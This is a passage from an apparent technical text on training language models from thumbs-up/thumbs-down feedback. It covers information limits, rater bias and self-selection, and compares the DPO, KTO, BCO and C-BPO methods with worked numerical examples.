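| Binary verdict | One response, against a personal standard | Users | One click | Degree, reasons, better alternatives |
| Pairwise preference | Two responses to one prompt | Raters, sometimes users | Reading two responses | Whether either is good, and by how much one wins |
| Ranking | Several responses to one prompt | Raters | Reading them all | Whether any is good, and the gaps between places |
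| Numerical rating | One response, on a scale | Raters, sometimes users | Reading one response and settling on a number | Reasons, and a shared meaning for the numbers |
| Ratings on several qualities | One response, on several scales | Raters | Several decisions per response | How much each quality matters |
| Marks on passages | Parts of one response | Raters | Close reading | Omissions, and what should replace the marked text |
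| Written comment | Whatever the writer chooses to mention | Raters and users | Writing a sentence or more | A score, and anything the writer didn't mention |
| Corrected answer | One response, by improving it | Raters, experts, users who edit drafts | Enough skill and time to write a better answer | Which changes mattered most, and why |
| Implicit signs | Nothing directly | All users | No extra effort | The reason for the behaviour |

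*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Jeon and colleagues to treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The options are up and down for a thumb rating, the two responses for a paired comparison, and every answer the person could have written for a correction. The number of options limits how much the developer can learn from the choice.

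### How many bits a judgement can carry

Information theory measures this limit in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. When the options have unequal probabilities p, the average is lower:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

| Judgement | Possible outcomes | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
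| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down, equally likely | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two responses | 2 | 1 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine responses | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| Button that users press once in 1,000 responses | 2, very unequal | 0.011 |

Ranking nine responses, as some of OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, yields 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. If ironing beats the hot wash and the hot wash beats bleach, then ironing must beat bleach. The table also leaves out reading time. A pair requires reading two responses to get one bit, while a balanced verdict requires reading only one. Ranking nine responses gives about two bits per response, slightly less than a five-point rating that uses the whole scale evenly.

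However, people rarely use a rating scale evenly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, includes 563,612 responses that users rated with a thumbs up or down, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. With that split, a rating carries at most 0.73 bits of information on average. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every rating is positive, so the ratings carry no information, while comparisons between the same items still do. As an assistant gets better at satisfying people, more of its ratings are positive, and they become less useful for finding further improvements.

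*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, or one in 1,000. Hearts are rare, so each one carries about 10 bits of information, while each message without one carries only about 0.0014. On average, it takes about 88 responses to match the one bit from a verdict that is equally likely to be good or bad. But a million responses could still carry up to about 11,400 bits.

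All these figures assume that people judge without error. Suppose one of two responses really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks it 75% of the time. The choice then carries

1 − H(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

and it takes more than five such choices to match one from a flawless judge. An accuracy of 75% may sound low, but two people with that accuracy who err independently would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The agreement rates that *Open Problems* collects from early RLHF projects run from 63% to 77%. By the same calculation, even 77% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of 87% and only 0.44 bits per choice.

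That calculation is too harsh because it treats all disagreement as error. One person may want the quickest way to remove wax and another the safest, and both may choose correctly for themselves. Bits also don't measure whether the information is relevant. A contractor could supply 18.5 bits by ranking nine answers to the wax question without conveying that this cloth is polyester.

### Lenient users, strict users and hard questions

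Thumbs have a further difficulty that comparisons mostly avoid, which is that people have different standards. A simple model makes the chance of a thumbs-up a logistic function of the response's quality, r, minus the user's standard, t:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − t))

Suppose the ironing answer has a quality of 1 and the hot-wash answer 0. A lenient user has a standard of 0, and a strict user has a standard of 3.

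| | Lenient user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the ironing answer a thumbs-up | 73% | 12% |
| Gives the hot-wash answer a thumbs-up | 50% | 5% |
| Prefers ironing to the hot wash | 73% | 73% |

If the lenient user gets the hot-wash answer and the strict user gets the ironing answer, the hot-wash answer is about four times as likely to get a thumbs-up, even though it is worse. The threshold problem is that a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell a good response to a strict user from a poor response to a lenient one.

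Averaging over many users would correct for differences in strictness if they all rated the same responses. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) worked out how many users it takes to rank items in an idealized case. Everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each user has a hidden threshold and approves of every item above it. The ratings can distinguish two items only if some user's threshold falls between them. If every user had the same threshold, the ratings would only split the items into two groups. A full ranking therefore needs both lenient and strict users, and the developer can't know in advance which users are which.

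Villemaud and colleagues proved that ranking n items almost perfectly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings takes a number of users that grows as n², while sorting them completely by comparison takes a number of comparisons that grows as n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users against roughly 660 comparisons. A perfect ranking from thumbs ratings takes infinitely many users on average, because two items may be almost equally good and some user's threshold for a thumbs-up has to fall between them.

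An assistant's developer has fewer ratings to compare than in Villemaud's model, where one user can rate many items and many users can rate the same item. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT's responses vary at random, so each is likely to be unique, and usually only one person sees it. The developer could try to estimate each user's standard from past ratings, but most users leave too few. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 users in their sample gave about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, roughly one for every two people.

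The last row of the table shows why comparisons are easier to pool. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, and the same user's standard lowers both. Some questions are also harder than others, and a good attempt at a hard one may still disappoint. If the difficulty of the prompt lowers every answer to it by d, the comparison between answers A and B becomes

(r_A − d − t) − (r_B − d − t) = r_A − r_B

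and both d and t drop out. A strict user with a hard question and a lenient user with an easy one then provide the same kind of evidence about which answer is better.

Subtracting each person's standard works only when that standard shifts their ratings of all answers by the same amount. It doesn't reconcile people who want different things. For example, the owner of a polyester tablecloth may prefer the hot wash, while the owner of a cotton one may prefer the iron.

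The subtraction also removes useful information about how good each answer is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Suppose that, after allowing for difficulty and the user's standard, the two wax answers score 5 and 4. The user would approve of each at least 98% of the time. If they score −4 and −5 instead, the user would approve of each less than 2% of the time. In both cases, the user prefers the first answer with a probability of 73%.

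A person who can only choose between A and B cannot report that both answers are bad, and the training data will still record one of them as "chosen". An option for a tie doesn't help, because two excellent answers can also tie. A "both are bad" button would help, but it adds a verdict on quality to the comparison. With a thumbs-down, the user can reject an answer without having seen another. Verdicts therefore keep some of the information that comparisons discard, although each one depends on a personal standard.

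### Silence and self-selection

Most responses get no rating. In Nam's data, Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports higher rates for an earlier public chatbot, with a thumbs-up on 2.6% of messages and a thumbs-down on 2.2%, but only 31% of its users ever rated a message. A missing rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user disliked the answer.

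People have many reasons not to press a feedback button. Nam and colleagues think the main one is a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, and among the 78 who answered a question about why they had not used the feedback features, the most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they were unaware of them. When users don't know they can give feedback, their silence doesn't show whether they thought a response was good or bad.

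Even when every user knows about the heart button, the lack of a heart is only weak evidence that a response was bad. Suppose that half of all responses are good, and that users give a heart to two in every 1,000 good responses and never to a bad one. After a response gets no heart, the probability that it was good falls from 50% to 49.95%. Han and colleagues label messages with a heart as 1 and those without one as 0. These labels are reasonable for training a model to predict whether a message will get a heart, but a 0 doesn't mean that users disliked the message.

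Feedback clicks are a biased sample of users' verdicts, because whether a user gives a verdict depends on what it would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A user whose tablecloth melted has a reason to go back to the chat and complain, while a user whose tablecloth came out clean may not return.

The bias can be very large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that a deployed system had 34% positive feedback and a corrected quality of 83%. If 83% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to click, only 34% of clicks will be positive. Morandi and Viswanathan took the reported figures from their own earlier filing on the same method, so they aren't independent evidence of how large the gap usually is.

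They also ran a simulation on a public collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored, treating its scores as the truth. The simulated users were more likely to click for some topics than for others, and more likely to click when dissatisfied. Across a range of click biases, the plain average of the clicks missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction missed by 4 to 13 points. It grouped the conversations by topic, estimated quality within each group, and weighted each group by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the clicks.

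That correction needed outside knowledge about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Similar methods without that knowledge were still off by 22 to 33 points. If a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates a and b, the developer sees only the thumbs-up share, q·a, and the thumbs-down share, (1 − q)·b. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine q, a and b, even if more clicks of the same kind make them more precise.

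It isn't clear whether satisfied or dissatisfied users click more often, though Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users do. About 80% of the Claude thumbs were positive, which would happen if 90% of users were satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked 2.25 times as often, or if only 60% were satisfied and satisfied users clicked 2.7 times as often. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people may be more likely to rate both notably good and notably bad conversations, which would underrepresent ordinary ones.

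The balance of positive and negative feedback also depends on how it is collected. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in users' replies to the model and found about 15 negative cases for every positive one. Their explanation is that users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it. The share of feedback that is positive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what users gain by giving it.

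Individual clicks still carry some information. Hired judges of the BlenderBot 3 conversations agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. But such a check covers only the messages that users clicked on.

This problem is smaller with raters because the developer decides which responses they judge. A developer can also partly reduce it with users by choosing whom to ask for feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed users two responses and asked them to choose one. If OpenAI picks those conversations at random, users' enthusiasm or anger doesn't affect who is asked, although it may still affect who answers.

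## Learning from a single good-or-bad label

The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models uses the difference between two responses' scores, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one response. To improve a model with these labels and no comparisons, developers can either train a classifier to predict the label and use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, or train the policy directly on the labelled responses.

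### A classifier as the reward model

The classifier has the same design as InstructGPT's reward model and gives each prompt and response a single score, s. The logistic function σ turns that score into a probability:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the second score fixed at zero. Training minimizes −log σ(s) after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(s)) after a thumbs-down. A score of 1 therefore means a 73% predicted chance of a thumbs-up, the same as the chance of winning a comparison with a one-point lead.

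The rest of training can proceed as it did for InstructGPT, with the classifier's score as the reward. Han and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, trained on reactions from users of Meta's assistant. Low scores for every answer to a hard question do no harm, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. But differences in strictness among users who ask the same question still add noise to the scores.

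A classifier can score responses that no user has seen, so the policy can train on its own latest responses. But this takes more computing than direct methods do. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reinforcement learning stage has to keep four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that predicts scores. Direct methods need only the first two, and they learn from stored responses instead of generating new ones.

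### DPO and the missing second response

The best-known direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs, but the methods for single labels build on its mathematics. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

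π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to the wax question, ironing and a hot wash, each 50% of the time. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and β is 1, the best policy recommends ironing 73% of the time. If β is 0.5, that rises to 88%, because the reward changes the policy more when β is smaller.

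A real model has an astronomical number of possible responses, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them, so nobody can compute it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it has the same value for both responses in a pair. When the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, Z(x) disappears. That leaves a loss that a computer can calculate, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

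loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each of the two terms is an implied reward, which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Steps are larger when the policy has the order wrong, with a weight of 0.88 if the rejected response's implied reward is higher by 2, compared with 0.12 if the preferred response's is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO in their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

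DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implied rewards of the two responses. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred response less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. For example, if the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses go from 0 and 0 to −1 and −5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred response. Their method adds a term to keep the preferred response's probability up, but it still needs pairs of responses.

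A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one response, so there is no second reward to subtract and Z(x) stays in the formula. The implied reward still measures how far the policy has moved towards or away from the response, but the developer needs something else to compare it with.

### How KTO works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the missing comparison from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. According to the theory, people value an outcome relative to a reference point, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They are also less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point. With Kahneman and Tversky's median figures, a gain of $100 has a subjective value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) applies the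 same idea to responses.

KTO's implied reward is the one in DPO without the β:

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

If the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the ironing answer, r is 2.

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for that prompt. This equals the average implied reward of the policy's own responses, so r − z₀ compares the labelled response with the policy's typical response. For an optimal policy, log Z(x) lowers r and z₀ by the same amount, so it cancels in r − z₀, much as it does in DPO.

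Calculating z₀ properly would mean generating many new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from the current batch of examples by pairing each prompt with the next prompt's response. In a batch of three, the wax question might get the answer about tomatoes, the tomato question the answer about cannonballs, and the cannonball question the answer about wax. If the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.9, KTO uses their average, 0.5, as the reference point for the whole batch. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero.

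The mismatch is deliberate because the matching responses are in the dataset only because someone singled them out as good or bad, so their implied rewards tend to be unusually high or low. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The estimate also gives every prompt in the batch the same reference point, so Z(x) no longer cancels exactly. Since z₀ describes the model's typical response, not the user's standard, a strict user's thumbs-down on a decent answer still counts as a bad label.

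KTO then turns the distance from the reference point into a value:

v = λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) for a good label

v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for a bad label

The loss is averaged over all examples, using λ_D − v for those labeled good ("desirable") and λ_U − v for those labeled bad ("undesirable"). The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The logistic function replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original curve because the original makes training numerically unstable. The new curve flattens out in both directions, and β determines how soon.

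Suppose β is 0.1, the reference point z₀ is 0.5, the implied reward r is 2 and both weights are 1. Then β(r − z₀) is 0.15, and σ(0.15) is 0.54. If the user gave a thumbs-up, the loss is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and training makes the response more probable. If the user gave a thumbs-down, the loss is 0.54, and training makes the response less probable.

A 100-token response reaches an implied reward of 50 if each token is only 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model. In the table below, the push is the rate at which the loss changes with r. The push determines how strongly the example moves the policy.

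| Implied reward | Label | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good | 0.46 | 0.025 upwards |
| 2 | Bad | 0.54 | 0.025 downwards |
| 50 | Good | 0.007 | 0.0007 upwards |
| 50 | Bad | 0.993 | 0.0007 downwards |

At 50, both labels push about 36 times less than at 2. That makes sense for the good label, because the policy already strongly favours the response. But the bad label also barely changes the policy, even though its loss is almost as high as it can go. This protects the model if the user hit the wrong button. But the user may have been right, and a policy that has become very confident about ironing wax out of tablecloths would learn almost nothing from someone whose polyester cloth melted.

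Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that real feedback is noisy, so an example that strongly contradicts the policy may well have the wrong label, but they warn that KTO may neglect examples that are hard but necessary. Their remedy is a lower β and more passes through the data. With β at 0.01, the bad label at 50 would have a push of 0.0024, more than three times stronger than before.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

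Real feedback rarely splits evenly, so the weights matter. From their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

(λ_D × number of good labels) / (λ_U × number of bad labels)

is between 1 and 1.5. With one good label for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The thumbs in *Who's in Charge?* had the opposite imbalance, with about four positive ratings for every negative one. There, λ_D could be 1 and λ_U between about 2.7 and 4.

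The recommended range gives good labels slightly more total weight than bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion in prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good output more than they punish bad output, and that tasks such as preventing toxic text may need the opposite setting. They also think people's sense of a text's quality almost certainly differs from their feelings about money. Prospect theory is therefore better read as the inspiration for KTO than as evidence that it works.

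The weights correct for the number of labels, but not for self-selection among the users who gave them.

### KTO's experiments in 2024

Before designing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. They used a simplified PPO that generated no new responses, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, at 30 billion parameters, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. A simple good-or-bad signal therefore worked surprisingly well. But on models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone, so matching DPO there is weak evidence that the signal is effective.

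They ran KTO on the same seven models, which came from the Pythia and Llama families and ranged from about 1 to 30 billion parameters. When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT produced models that rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept responses at roughly their previous length. The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO.

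The largest gap came from a different model, a 7-billion-parameter one that had already gone through SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained copies of it for one pass on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on school maths problems (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The scores are percentages:

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
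|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is large, but the knowledge and programming scores hardly changed. The lead also depended on the settings. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, KTO scored 45.0 on GSM8K, and with λ_D at 2 instead of 1, it scored 43.0. The models were small by current standards, and developers now train models on maths mostly with programs that check the answers. The scores are useful for comparing the two training methods, but they are weak evidence of what binary feedback would do for a leading model today.

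Ethayarajh and colleagues checked whether KTO benefits from having both responses in each pair. In the row with one answer per prompt, KTO used only one response from each pair, half the data that DPO had, and still scored 10 points higher on GSM8K. They repeated this on OpenAssistant, another public dataset, where keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. KTO's responses beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so we can conclude only that KTO did no worse with far less data.

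In another test they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and kept all the bad ones, so most bad responses were no longer paired with a good one. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed its DPO counterpart.

### Labels made from pairs

None of these tests used actual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of the labels by splitting preference pairs, assuming that the preferred response was good and the rejected one bad. They call this assumption naive and say they made it for simplicity.

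Labels made by splitting a preference pair differ from users' clicks. A rejected response may be excellent and still lose to a better one, so "bad" in this data only means "worse than the other response". A user who gives a thumbs-down has usually seen no alternative. Split data also has exactly one good and one bad label for every prompt, unless the researchers discard some. Because the same person judged both responses by the same standard, and nobody had to feel strongly enough to click, split data mostly avoids differing standards and self-selection, the main difficulties with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

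Experiments that kept one answer per prompt or discarded good examples show that KTO can train on unpaired data and with very unequal numbers of good and bad labels. But each label in those experiments still came from a comparison between answers. Discarding good examples at random also distorts the data much less than collecting labels in a product, where a user's chance of giving one depends on how they felt. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that judging such methods properly requires deploying the trained models in real settings.

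### When to prefer DPO

For feedback that is already binary, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO, especially if the labels are unbalanced. For preference pairs, they recommend DPO when the data has little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may then fail to learn some of what the pairs contain. They expect KTO to do better when the comparisons come from many people with conflicting tastes, as they believe is the case in most public datasets.

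Part of this advice rests on a proof about what happens when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer ironing, 40% prefer the hot wash, and DPO's β is 0.1. The best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of ironing by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write the hot-wash answer, the trained policy will still write it 1.7 times as often as the ironing answer. Odds of 100 to 1 are not unusual between long responses, since a 5% advantage on each of 100 tokens is enough to produce them. With equal weights, KTO's update always shifts the balance towards the majority's choice.

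That is an advantage only if the majority's preference should prevail. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that favoring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that raters may not represent the wider public. If the 40% own polyester tablecloths, the better response would ask about the fabric, and neither loss function can produce that response from labels on the other two responses.

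### BCO and a different reference point

Binary classifier optimization (BCO), the method that Jung and colleagues propose, combines the two routes. It trains a classifier to tell good responses from bad ones, but the classifier's score is the policy's own implied reward, so training the classifier trains the policy. Here the implied reward includes the β, as in DPO, and δ is the reference point:

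loss = −log σ(r − δ) for a good label

loss = −log σ(δ − r) for a bad label

Jung and colleagues proved that, for any pair of responses, these two losses add up to more than the DPO loss for that pair. Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper limit on the DPO loss, even if training never pairs the two responses. The gap between the sum and the DPO loss depends on δ. If a good response has an implied reward of 3 and a bad one has 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. With δ at 0, the two BCO losses add up to 1.36. With δ at 2, halfway between the rewards, they add up to 0.63, the lowest possible total for this pair. In practice, BCO sets δ halfway between the average implied rewards of the good and bad examples, and updates it with a moving average during training.

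KTO's reference point can't go below zero. When Jung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with KTO, the reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. They argue that this holds the policy back, because the average implied reward of the training responses normally has to become negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect the estimated reference point to approach zero when SFT has already used the same good examples, but they consider this harmless and suggest skipping the calculation in that case.

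BCO and KTO also treat extreme examples differently. With β at 0.1 and the same reference point, BCO's push on the bad response with an implied reward of 50 is 0.099, about 140 times KTO's. BCO therefore learns from the user with the melted tablecloth, but it learns just as strongly from a misclick.

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of preference pairs, KTO improved on SFT but generally trailed DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated responses on a five-point scale, they counted only the top rating as a thumbs-up. BCO beat DPO on all four models there, and KTO beat DPO only on the small ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, BCO raised one 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against an early version of GPT-4 from 26.9% to 31.4%, while DPO reached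 29.5% and KTO 27.8%. The margins of error were about 2 points either way.

These results conflict with those of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found KTO ahead of DPO on UltraFeedback, which Jung and colleagues also used. Different settings may explain part of the conflict. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method on the preference pairs, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend ten times that for KTO. On HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues report a KTO weight of 1.58 for the thumbs-down examples, which were already the majority. If that isn't a notation error, the ratio of total weight on good examples to total weight on bad ones was about 0.4, far below the recommended minimum of 1.

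Response length may also have affected the verdicts. BCO's and DPO's responses to the preference-pair prompts were longer than KTO's, and Jung and colleagues observe that performance rose roughly in proportion to length. A judge that favours long answers would produce the same pattern. The Arena-Hard result is more convincing because BCO's responses there were about as long as DPO's.

Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as their main limitation. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from chats that people had shared, but those people did not rate the responses. Raters did score each response on a scale, so BCO's thumbs-down means "below the top rating" rather than just "worse than the other response", which makes it closer to a real user's thumbs-down.

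### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers independent of KTO and BCO have mostly tested KTO alongside other methods. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compares five methods for training a chatbot to comfort people in distress. All five worked, and some did better than DPO, but the KTO data again came from splitting pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as effective in practice, though it has an extra setting to tune. The paper's proposed method, EXPO, did better than KTO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The tests used different data, models and judges, so they support only the broad conclusion that single labels can train a model about as well as pairs, and don't show which loss is best.

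KTO's simplicity has also helped it spread to other kinds of language model. A diffusion language model refines all parts of a response over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so it is hard to calculate the probability of a whole response, which both DPO and KTO require. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced that probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it. For the reference point, they used the average implied reward of the labelled examples in the batch, without mismatched pairs or a floor at zero. This avoids extra computing, and each example needs about half as much computing as a preference pair.

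An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original in about 66% of cases on one dataset and 62% on UltraFeedback. Training on binary labels therefore helped, though possibly less than training on pairs would have. The UltraFeedback labels also came from split pairs. Jindal and colleagues found that removing good examples hurt performance more than removing bad ones, which fits the advice to give good labels slightly more weight.

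### Personalising a model

All the methods so far produce one model for everyone, which is a problem when one user wants the quickest way to remove wax and another wants the safest. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses good and bad labels to fit a model to one person. To teach the model how that person differs from everyone else, the method labels everything they wrote in the past as good and a sample of other people's writing as bad. The labels are based only on who wrote each text, not on clicks or anyone's judgment of it.

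Treating other people's writing as bad examples has an obvious flaw, because that writing isn't bad. Two reviewers may both write clear sentences and mention the price, and a model that learns to avoid the second reviewer's text will also learn to avoid these shared habits. Ma and colleagues tested five writing tasks, including headlines, abstracts and product reviews, and measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user had written. Plain KTO and BCO both scored lower on all five than fine-tuning on the user's own texts. BCO beat KTO on every task, which is independent evidence in its favour, though the setting is far from ordinary feedback.

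Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from research on learning with only positive and unlabelled examples. It treats the other people's texts as a mixture, in which a share α is writing that the target user could also have produced. Suppose α is 0.5, the average loss from labelling the other people's texts as bad is 0.9, and the loss from labelling the user's own texts as bad is 1.2. Since 0.9 is halfway between 1.2 and 0.6, the loss on the truly different texts must be 0.6:

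(0.9 − 0.5 × 1.2) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

C-BPO trains on this corrected loss, so it no longer penalizes what the user has in common with others. If the subtraction gives a negative number, C-BPO sets the corrected loss to zero. It also keeps separate running averages for the user's texts and other people's texts, so that the larger group doesn't skew the reference point towards itself.

With the correction, the method beat simple fine-tuning on all five tasks. For reviews, the word-overlap score rose from 0.319 to 0.353, while KTO scored 0.298 and BCO 0.315. The method also beat a DPO-based method that has to generate its own rejected responses. Using more text from other people improved the results only when the target user had a long enough history, and made them worse when the user had little history.

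Word overlap measures how closely a response imitates the user's writing, but a person who asks for help with a review may want something better than their usual style. C-BPO also needs other users' raw texts in one place, which Ma and colleagues recognize as a privacy risk. It works without thumbs ratings because the user's past writing supplies the good examples. A version that relied on each person's ratings would soon run short of them, because most people rate few responses.

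## Ratings, rankings, comments and corrections compared with a thumb

A thumb takes a second, while a written comment or a corrected answer can take minutes. The extra effort is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than the same effort spent on thumbs or simple choices would. KTO can learn from single good-or-bad labels about as well as DPO learns from pairs, so thumbs are a fairly strong alternative to richer feedback. Few experiments compare types of feedback using equal amounts of people's time. Most use the same prompts or responses for each type, which helps to show what the feedback contains but not whether it justifies the extra time.

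### Ratings against pairs

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared five-point ratings with pairwise preferences for German-to-English machine translation. The study used 400 pairs of translations of TED talk sentences. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, and 14 compared them in pairs, with the option of no preference.

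The students found choosing slightly easier than rating, but they agreed with one another about equally on both tasks. Both scored between 0.23 and 0.24 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on the ratings was easier to improve afterwards. Some students were stricter than others, and adjusting for each student's average and spread raised it to 0.28. When the researchers kept only the students who were most consistent on items shown twice, agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings, with eight students left, and 0.39 for pairs, with five left.

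The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used each model to improve a translation system. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, the system scored 27.0 before this training, 27.8 after training with pairs and 28.1 with ratings. When they replaced the students' judgements with scores calculated from human translations, ratings still did better, at 28.2 against 27.8 for pairs. The small advantage of ratings therefore can't be due only to how reliably the students used the scale.

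*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024), made a similar comparison for general assistants. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. At least three annotators usually did each task. The researchers discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no overall winner, which left 6,766 for training. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 tasks in which the model must identify the better of two responses.

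| Training signal | RewardBench score |
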